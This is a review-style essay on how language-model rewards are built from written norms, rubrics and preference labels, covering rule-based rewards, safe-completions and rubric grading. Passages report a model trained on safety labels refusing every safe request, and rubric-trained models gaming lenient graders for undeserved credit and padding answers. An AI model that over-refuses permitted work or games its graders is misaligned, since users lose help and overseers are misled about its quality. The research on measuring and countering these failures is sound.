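The other failure occurred when OpenAI first trained a language model on the human safety labels. The model refused every safe request in the evaluation set, which also gave it a perfect safety score.

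Raters followed their instructions, writing or choosing an ideal response to each prompt and scoring others lower, so the labels didn't favour unnecessary refusals. But for prompts that deserved an answer, only a third of the sets included a refusal among the poor responses. Across the data, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. The reward model learned to give refusals almost the same score as helpful answers, so refusing reliably earned a high reward during reinforcement learning. Safety comparisons had this effect even though they made up only 1% of the reward model's data.

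OpenAI corrected the dataset by hand. For every prompt that the model should answer, the researchers replaced one of the poorer responses with a refusal from a list of about 50 refusals. The human-label model in the table above was trained on the corrected data.

So a reward model can fail to learn a norm even when every label follows it. Here the raters knew that safe requests deserved answers, but they seldom saw comparisons in which they could show it. This makes it risky to infer raters' standards from the behaviour of a model trained on their labels. Rule-based rewards avoid this problem because the grader penalises an unnecessary refusal whenever the language model produces one during training.

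### Instructions for raters and prompts for a grader

Mu and colleagues introduce their method by describing how researchers prepare to collect human labels. Researchers write rules for a good response that are precise enough for different raters to reach the same verdict, and they often add examples. A simplified instruction for hard refusals might tell raters to give 7 to a short apology and statement of inability, take off a point for each fault, such as judgmental language, and give 1 to anything with disallowed content. Mu and colleagues note that such instructions and examples are "ideal for use in a few-shot LLM classification task", which means they can be given to a language model almost unchanged.

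Replacing raters with a grader that has read their instructions makes sense only if the raters' job was to apply those instructions. If they had been reporting their own preferences, as people do in a survey of favourite films, the grader couldn't have answered for them. So OpenAI treated the labels as norm judgments, at least for this part of its feedback, even though they reached the reward model as ordinary comparisons. This argument doesn't apply to the helpfulness data, which OpenAI continued to collect from people.

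Human raters and graders both need repeated correction. OpenAI audited a sample of its raters' labels every week, looked for gaps in the instructions and sent out new instructions. For example, it had asked raters to collect "diverse" responses, then had to explain what it meant and give examples. To correct a grader, researchers test its prompt on the labelled responses, study the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, often several times. Their corrections then apply to all the data at once. With human raters, researchers may not discover a problem with the instructions until they have trained a whole language model, and fixing it may mean discarding old labels.

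Grading with a language model is faster, but Mu and colleagues warn that it reduces human supervision and could magnify the model's own biases. Human raters who meet an odd case can complain about the instructions or do something unexpected, as with the hotline, and an audit may pick this up. Mu and colleagues suggest measuring the model's biases and using human data alongside the rules.

The OpenAI researchers also concede that the method suits behaviour that people can divide into "explicit, easy-to-judge propositions and rules", and would be harder to apply to a task such as writing a good essay. It is much easier to write a rule that forbids slang than one that checks whether an argument is coherent. They suggest using rules to enforce specific requirements and leaving coherence to the reward model trained on preferences. Their experiments divided the work similarly, with rules catching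 needless refusals and the helpful-only reward model judging the quality of the answers.

### Teaching the policy itself

OpenAI said it had used rule-based rewards since GPT-4's launch, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to keep using them. In December 2024 it announced a different way to use its safety policies. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI taught the text of these policies to its reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

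OpenAI first gave a model the relevant policy, recorded its reasoning and answer, and then removed the policy from the example. A model trained on many such examples learned to recall the policy and reason about it without seeing it. During reinforcement learning, the reward model also had access to the policies.

OpenAI explained what was new in its method by writing that RLHF and Constitutional AI "use safety specifications only to generate training labels", so the model has to work out the standard from examples. Here a developer says directly that the safety labels in RLHF came from written norms. But OpenAI was promoting its newer method, and the description fits its own guidelines better than it fits Anthropic's early harmlessness data, for which raters mostly decided what "harmful" meant.

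### Safe-completions

OpenAI changed the reward again for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, begin with a fault in refusal-centred training. They gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. The answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases, but o3 had learned to decide mainly by the user's apparent intent.

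Safe-completion training judges the response instead. A safety score, s, measures how well the response follows the policy. It is 1 for full compliance and 0 for a serious or definite violation, with values between for minor ones. A helpfulness score, h, also runs from 0 to 1. The reward is

reward = h × s

Suppose a user asks for something that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A detailed answer might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might get 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The general explanation earns the highest reward, whereas under the older training the model had to choose between a full answer and a refusal.

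When the policy rules out even a general answer, the model can still earn a high reward for a well-explained refusal because h includes indirect helpfulness. This covers safe alternatives, clear reasons for refusing and support for the user's wellbeing. The helpfulness score therefore contains a norm about how to refuse. It doesn't measure what users want, since many of them wanted the answer that the model declined to give.

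OpenAI rewrote the policy on criminal advice at the same time. The policy used to depend on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the response would make the wrongdoing materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not usable instructions. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

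The standard for a good refusal also changed. In the 2024 experiments, an ideal hard refusal was an apology and a statement of inability, and any additional content counted against it. In the 2025 evaluation, a bare refusal gets the lowest helpfulness rating, 1 out of 4, and concrete alternatives can raise it to 3. The 2024 policy was only a simplified example, but o3 also refused in a single sentence. A preference label collected under the older standard would now favor the refusal that the 2025 evaluation rates as less helpful.

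Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on otherwise identical models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer than the other model on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. On malicious prompts, its safe responses scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on the four-point scale. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about crime, but when it failed, its responses tended to be less harmful. GPT-5 also did better than o3, though those two models differ in much more than their safety training.

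In addition to automated graders, 3 to 5 people reviewed each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They hadn't seen OpenAI's policy and used their own judgment.

| Comparison | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-completion model | 90% | 53% |
| Refusal-trained model | 87% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |

The reviewers also tended to choose the safe-completion models when asked which response better balanced helping and avoiding harm. So, unlike in the Sparrow experiment, people who had never read the policy still approved of behaviour that followed it. Yuan and colleagues say these judgments reflect public perceptions of safety, but they recruited reviewers with a strong record on professional tasks, not a sample of the public. They also explicitly asked the reviewers to weigh harm against helpfulness, rather than just to pick the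 response they liked.

Other researchers have since worked on better refusals, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safe but informative responses. Its own method makes refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Beyond refusals

OpenAI has since applied written criteria to qualities that are harder to define than a refusal. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained a model on synthetic conversations that test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation has its own criteria for a good response. In one, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a study that the assistant cited earlier. The criteria require the assistant to retract the claim clearly, avoid inventing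 another citation and offer only claims that the user can check.

These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. Compared with a model that had the same amount of training without them, the new model scored higher on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety, honesty and benefit to users. Jagadeesh and colleagues found statistically significant improvements on 30 evaluations and significant declines on 3. Training on the traits in health conversations alone also improved results on 17 evaluations unrelated to health.

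The researchers don't present the traits as an answer to which values AI should have, and they leave that question to public deliberation. OpenAI itself chose five values when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. In the trait data, though, a value like truthfulness affects the reward through criteria written for a single conversation. For example, a rule about retracting a claim on Crohn's disease is useful only where someone has made such a claim, whereas the 21 propositions of 2024 could apply to any refusal.

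## Rubrics written for each prompt

Since 2025, many researchers have given each prompt its own criteria, as OpenAI did in its trait data. The criteria form a rubric, a weighted list that a grader applies to the response. A fixed list can work for refusals, but a list general enough to cover both a chemistry problem and a question about a drug dose can require a correct answer but can't specify the dose.

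The method spread quickly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a mid-2026 survey by Chen, Han and colleagues, describes uses in healthcare, law, education, finance and scientific research, and extensions from text to images, video and audio. In August, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) called it "a standard way to post-train language models" on tasks without checkable answers in *Rubric Dropout*. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on fairly small open models, so it shows the method's popularity among researchers better than its share of training at the largest developers.

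### From a reference answer to a reward

The usual starting point is *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The researchers collected about 20,000 medical prompts and as many scientific ones, with reference answers. A language model read each prompt and its reference answer and wrote a rubric, which had 7.5 criteria on average. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake to avoid. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

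During training, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. A grader, GPT-4o-mini, decided for each criterion whether the response met it, and a formula turned the verdicts into a reward:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here k is the number of criteria, w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a longer rubric doesn't allow a larger reward. Training then raises the probability of responses that score above the average for their prompt.

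One medical prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq, a unit of chemical amount. The reference answer is only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidosis quickly can cause harm. The table uses four of the rubric's seven criteria and three invented responses.

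| Criterion | Weight | Gives all 780 mEq | Gives 150 mEq, no formula | Names no dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | yes | no | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | no | yes | no |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 | no | yes | yes |
| Says the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reward | | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The second response earns (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 3.0 = 0.67, and a response that met all four criteria would earn 1. Worryingly, the first response, which recommends an overdose, scores higher than the third, which explains the danger and leaves the dose to a doctor. Under the instructions to the rubric writer, a response that lacks an essential element is invalid, but a weighted sum only lowers its score.

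A question with a checkable right answer is the simplest case of the same formula. For "What is 17 × 23?", the rubric needs one criterion, "the answer is 391". The weight cancels out, so the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Developers already used this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to train models on mathematics and coding. Only the formula is the same, because a program can compare a number with 391 without error, while a language model has to judge whether a paragraph "explains" something.

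### Rubrics against simpler rewards

Gunjal and colleagues tested the medical models on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. In one experiment they trained on about 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
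| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric on its own added about 8 points to the plain score, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. The paper's weakest rubric method beat the reference answer alone by only 0.3 points, though the paper describes this as a clear lead. A fixed set of four generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics for individual prompts.

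On HealthBench, the best rubric method beat the plain 1-to-10 score by up to 31% in relative terms. But HealthBench also scores responses against rubrics, so it favours models trained on them. GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, is a better check, and the relative gain there was 7%.

Changing the details of the rubric had a fairly small effect on the HealthBench score. Using only the essential criteria lowered it from 37.2% to 34.9%, so the additional criteria helped. Removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the pitfalls didn't help because a model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes another model will make.

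### Letting the grader weigh the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues call the formula above explicit aggregation. They also tried implicit aggregation, in which the grader reads the whole rubric with its importance labels and is told to consider all the criteria together and give a single score from 1 to 10 for "the overall quality of the response". Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall, and the 7% and 31% gains and all the rubric scores in the table above come from it.

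So the researchers split up the overall judgment and then brought it back. NVIDIA found something similar with HelpSteer, where one helpfulness rating slightly outperformed five attributes with tuned weights. But the plain 1-to-10 score, an overall judgment made without the rubric, did much worse. The criteria seem to help mainly by specifying what the grader should check, and the grader then weighs them better than fixed weights do. It can mark down the whole response because 780 mEq is dangerous, however well the response applies the formula.

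Implicit aggregation gives the grader more discretion, because the developer writes down the standards but not how much each one counts. Human raters have similar discretion when they receive guidelines and then choose the better response. With explicit aggregation, the developer can trace a low reward to a particular criterion and change its weight.

### Graders that give credit too easily

A model trained against a rubric can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with a panel of three stronger models. At regular intervals, they calculated the share of criteria for which the trained model had newly gained credit but which all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science. With a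 better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it didn't grow, staying between 15% and 28%.

The errors fell into three groups of similar size:

- The criterion had several parts, and the response met only some of them.
- The grader filled in something that the response had left unstated.
- The grader accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weaker grader made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

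*Rubrics as Rewards* also used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, both in training and in the main HealthBench evaluation. The model's judgments on individual criteria matched those of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel 82.9% of the time in medicine and 75.8% in science. Some of the reported HealthBench gain may therefore come from points that a stricter grader would not have given, though lenient grading can't explain the gain on multiple-choice questions.

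Yang and colleagues saw the same divergence on test questions from outside the training data. The training grader's scores for a medical model kept climbing to 72%, while a stronger grader's scores peaked at 31.2% and then fell. To counter this, they drop a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. Otherwise, a model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can collect credit for "well-organized" on every prompt. Dropping criteria makes such tricks earn credit less reliably. In the best case, it raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. Quality still fell by about 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when no criteria were dropped.

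Another approach leaves the grader less to decide. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about images, where some criteria have exact answers. If a response should give the time on a clock, a language model extracts the time stated in the response, and a program compares it with the correct time. The language model never sees the correct time, so it can't fill it in for a response that left it out. When the researchers revealed the correct answers to the language model, the rate of undeserved credit for responses with no final answer rose from 11.5% to 15.7%. Across 15 benchmarks, the method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The method still gave undeserved credit in 18% of cases when responses were designed to fool it.

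### Good grading of an incomplete rubric

A better grader can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from the original model and the medical model trained with their stronger grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

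A possible reason is the balance of criteria in the rubrics. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts that belong in a good answer is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. The trained model's responses became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The researchers acknowledge that this link is a correlation, and they didn't test what happens when the balance of criteria changes.

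Other studies in Chen and colleagues' survey also find model-written rubrics weak. On 1,147 difficult comparisons, replacing them with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average. Carelessly generated rubrics can be worse than none. In one test, they cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%. Some kinds of quality may be impossible to capture in a list of criteria. On a set of expert legal tasks, rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150 with the correct quality ranking, while pairwise comparison, the older method, reached 0.908.

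Several projects in 2026 tried to repair the rubrics themselves. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instructs the rubric writer not to let templates, keyword stuffing or excessive length earn a high score. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while keeping the original intent of each criterion. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that some aspects of quality got steadily worse as the total score rose. One of their two remedies uses an overall preference signal to find and fill gaps in the rubric.

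### When easy criteria make up for hard ones

Even a grader that applies every criterion correctly can reward a bad answer, as the bicarbonate example showed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how much of this problem comes from adding up the verdicts. It trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each prompt. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, not used in training, that ask whether the response gets the main decision right for this user.

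| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text. The incentive was visible before any training. When the researchers edited the original model's answers, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation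 lowered it by only 0.9.

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A response earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in that group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In medicine, ProRubric did no better than giving the same criteria to a grader for one overall score. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the overall score recovered at most 3.2.

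Mahmoud and colleagues blame incomplete rubrics for this kind of failure, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames adding up the scores. The results in the table are compatible with both explanations. Keeping the criteria but dropping the plain sum recovers 9 to 11 of the 28 lost points. About 17 points stay lost even with a single group, when there is nothing to add up, so the sum can't be the whole explanation. Part of the remaining gap may come from the original model's conservative answers, which do well on appropriateness but omit much of what the detailed criteria require.

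A language model, not clinicians, scored both measures, but two judges working without a rubric also preferred the original medical model. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

### Whose standards the criteria state

The bicarbonate rubric mixes different kinds of standards. Correcting the acidity only partly at first is a norm of medical practice, and a response should follow it whatever the reference answer recommends. The 150 mEq dose comes from that one answer, so a response with a different but equally safe dose could fail an essential criterion. Another criterion requires the calculation to be shown step by step, which is closer to a preference about presentation.

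A chemistry rubric from the same project shows how little a reference answer may contribute to the criteria. The answer is only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, but the rubric has seven criteria. One requires an explanation of how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word comes from the question and is presumably a mistake for "emulsifiers", so a response that pointed out the mistake instead of giving the explanation might lose credit.

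A grader gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, whether it concerns a rule of medicine, a copied figure or a misspelling. Each verdict has the form of a norm judgment, but that doesn't mean anyone holds the criterion as a norm.

Rubrics based on experts' judgments are more likely to state professional norms. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, which is expensive. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method for a narrow task at Vanguard, an investment company. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, including whether the rewrite kept the user's intent. Before using the resulting scores in training, they checked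 them against expert labels they had set aside.

Other rubrics are derived from preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a rubric writer by rewarding it when its criteria rank the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. *MatrixReward* (2026) shows a rubric writer four ranked answers and asks it to find what separates them, treating the ranking as "guidance, not ground truth". Criteria found this way may be norms that people applied, or only features that preferred answers tend to share.

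The need for consistent grading also influences which criteria go into a rubric. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) instructs the rubric writer to avoid vague words such as "good" and to favour objective checks. A grader can easily check whether an answer mentions a hospital, but the physicians' criterion about the feverish baby is harder to apply because the grader must decide when a referral counts as buried.

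## Can written principles account for ordinary preference labels?

The developers described so far wrote their standards first and then gathered judgments about them. Several research groups have instead started with existing preference labels, from raters who only picked the better response, and looked for written principles that would lead to the same choices.

### Consensus, conflict and indifference

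In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tested two public datasets this way: PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 comparison dataset. Neither dataset comes with a complete list of the principles behind it, so the researchers took 21 from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that sought public input on how a model should behave. The list includes "be helpful", "avoid harm", "avoid professional advice" and "protect free speech".

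The measurement has five steps:

1. For every pair of responses and every principle, GPT-4o decides which response follows the principle better. It can also answer that neither does.
2. Each pair then falls into one of three groups. In a consensus, at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other. In a conflict, two principles favour different responses. In indifference, no principle favours either.
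3. Among the consensus pairs, the researchers count how often a rater chose the response that the principles count against. They call this share arbitrariness.
4. For every two principles that conflict, they count how often the rater's choice agreed with each. From these win rates they calculate a priority weight, w, for every principle, so that σ(w₁ − w₂) predicts how often the first beats the second. This is the same formula that reward models use for responses.
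5. They rank the principles by weight, for raters and for models, and calculate the share of principle pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. They call this the discrepancy. Identical rankings score 0%, reversed ones 100%, and unrelated ones about 50%.

In one pair from Anthropic's data, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. The first response asks whether it would help to understand how belief in God can be good for the friend. The second asks how the user wants to persuade the friend. GPT-4o judged that "balance both sides" and "avoid harm" favour the first response, while "be helpful" and "be obedient" favour the second. The rater chose the first, which counts as a win for balance and harm avoidance over helpfulness and obedience.

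### How raters and models compare

Between 15% and 20% of the pairs were conflicts, and the rest were consensus or indifference. The table shows arbitrariness and the discrepancy with the raters' overall preferences.

| Who or what chose | Arbitrariness, Anthropic | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, Anthropic | Discrepancy, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters, overall preference | 28.9% | 14.4% | | |
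| Raters, helpfulness only | | 20.0% | | 25.6% |
| Raters, safety only | | 14.0% | | 32.1% |
| Reward model (Llama-3 8B) | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model (Mistral 7B) | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral 7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
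| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |

"Arbitrariness" is a harsh name for the first measure. Anthropic's raters had not seen these 21 principles and mostly decided for themselves what "harmful" meant, yet their choices matched a consensus of the principles 71% of the time. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with raters only about 63% of the time, though pairs on which the principles reach a consensus are probably easier to judge than average. GPT-4o's tiny figures mean little because it also judged which response followed each principle, so they mostly reflect its agreement with itself.

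The PKU raters went against a consensus half as often as Anthropic's did. They had studied written definitions of harm, and the project had tested them against an answer key, so we would expect a lower rate if training teaches raters a norm. But the two datasets contain different responses, and the PKU pairs may be easier to judge.

These figures limit how much the list can explain. At most about 85% of pairs are free of conflict, and Anthropic's raters sided with the consensus 71.1% of the time, so a consensus can explain at most about 60% of their labels (0.85 × 0.711). For PKU the limit is about 73%. In the remaining pairs, the rater either went against the principles or had no clear direction from them.

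When principles conflicted, Anthropic's raters most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom. No principle won every time. Buyl and colleagues find it alarming that free speech, a fundamental right, ranked so low. But the ranking partly reflects the question Anthropic asked, because the raters' task was to identify harmful content, and under the free speech principle on Buyl and colleagues' list, the AI should protect speech "even when confronted with potentially harmful or offensive content".

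The reward models learned the raters' priorities fairly well. A discrepancy of 14.3% means that about 30 of the 210 pairs of principles are in the wrong order. The language models trained with those reward models did not move closer to the raters' priorities. All four discrepancies rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Buyl and colleagues suggest that RLHF may not pass on raters' discretion to language models. Their test is an odd way to check this, though, because the language model chooses between two finished responses, whereas RLHF trains it to write its own.

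### Recovering principles from the labels

A borrowed list of principles may leave out what raters cared about. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to propose the principles. The model sees one pair of responses at a time, with the rater's choice, and suggests rules that might explain that choice. A program groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies every remaining rule to all the pairs, and the rules that predict the most choices form a short "constitution", usually of five principles. To test the constitution, a language model uses it to choose between responses in pairs that were not used to write it.

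On AlpacaEval, a dataset of general requests that four people judged, GPT-4o matched 68.5% of the majority choices when it followed such a constitution and 72.6% when it had no principles and just picked the better response. A short list of principles can therefore predict about two thirds of these labels, but it adds nothing to what GPT-4o had already learned about people's preferences.

To test whether the principles carried any information, the researchers reversed all the labels and repeated the process. GPT-4o matched 26.9% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66.4% with one. Reversing GPT-4o's ordinary choices would have matched 72.3%, so much of the gain could come from the constitution somehow conveying that the worse response should win.

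In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) start with the differences between the two responses in each pair. They convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtract one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then describes the difference using 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair. A language model looks at examples of each feature and gives it a name, such as "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

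Across seven datasets, these features predicted labels with an average AUC of 0.672, where guessing gives 0.5. A reward model trained on the same labels reached 0.766. Movva and colleagues calculate that a handful of readable features achieves about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, so the result leaves out many cases in which correctness would determine which response raters prefer. NVIDIA's ratings suggest that correctness is a large part of what raters mean by "helpful".

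Even the reward model was far from a perfect score of 1, and one reason is that raters disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Raters differed on which response was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, counting the ratings that NVIDIA later filtered out. The researchers then looked for causes in a sample of these disagreements, many of which had more than one:

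| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |

If two raters choose one response and two choose the other, any single principle will match only two of the four choices, even if each rater is consistent. In one of Findeis and colleagues' experiments, principles derived from one group's choices reproduced 77% of those choices, while principles derived from another group's choices reproduced only 50%. The 77% figure is optimistic because the experiment used just 30 choices from the first group and tested the principles on the same choices they were derived from.

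People's preferences also depend on where they give feedback. In Anthropic's data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowers a response's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. On LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowers it by 31 points. Movva and colleagues call many of the LMArena votes misaligned. They reversed 1,000 of them before training a reward model, and its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The researchers supplied a norm that the voters' choices had contradicted, as Meta did when it left some pairs out of Llama 2's safety data.

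### Why a principle that predicts a choice may not explain it

In one of the seven datasets, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The raters were probably rejecting off-topic answers. Movva and colleagues read the responses and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, and three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A principle such as "avoid environmental topics" would predict these labels well, but it probably wasn't the raters' reason for choosing them.

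In a similarly odd result, Findeis and colleagues found that the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted 57% of the choices in a set of LMArena votes. Hardly anyone prefers a response because it is too long, but long responses often contain more of what the user needs, and people may have been voting for that.

If a rater always picks the more accurate of two responses, and the more accurate one is also more polite in 80 of 100 pairs, the principle "choose the politer response" will predict 80% of the labels even though the rater ignores politeness. Only the other 20 pairs can show that the rater is choosing by accuracy instead. With thousands of pairs and dozens of qualities that tend to occur together, several quite different constitutions can fit the same labels equally well, as Findeis and colleagues acknowledge.

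Preference labels also cannot reveal a norm that all the responses already follow, however strongly people hold it. Every rater may object to threats, but if neither response in any pair threatens the user, the labels will not reflect that objection. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its raters express.

Raters' own explanations provide some evidence that the features reflect their reasons. In a dataset that included written explanations, 60.4% of them matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. But people are often poor at describing why they chose something. A more convincing test would be to edit one quality of a response, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether raters change their choices.

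### Asking about facts and asking about rules

Even if researchers knew which rule a rater was applying, they might not be able to reconstruct the verdict by checking the facts that the rule mentions. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this with four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's restrictions on dogs, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in meals.

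For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts. Twenty people looked at each item and said which of the three features it had, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted any reported feature as a judgment that the item broke the rule. Another twenty people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 37.8% of all meals and on 63.3% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

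The researchers told a third group what the judgments were about, for example whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome", but still asked only about features. The gap remained, which suggests that the people who saw the rule didn't differ just because they understood the context better.

Errors that add up across features may explain some of it. If people wrongly report each of three features 10% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, 27% of acceptable items will count as violations. But people who had read the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features when each was considered individually. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because they ticked the features after giving their verdict, and someone who had just said "no violation" had a reason not to tick any. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that people judge violations as a whole, and that their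 judgment doesn't divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards depend on this kind of division. The researchers tested the grader against labels that recorded whether each proposition was true. High accuracy on those labels shows that the grader describes responses well, but not that someone who knew the policy and read the whole response would reach the same verdict. If graders answer as people do, verdicts assembled from propositions will be stricter than direct ones. For example, a refusal might contain a phrase that is strictly speaking judgmental but that a person applying the policy would accept.

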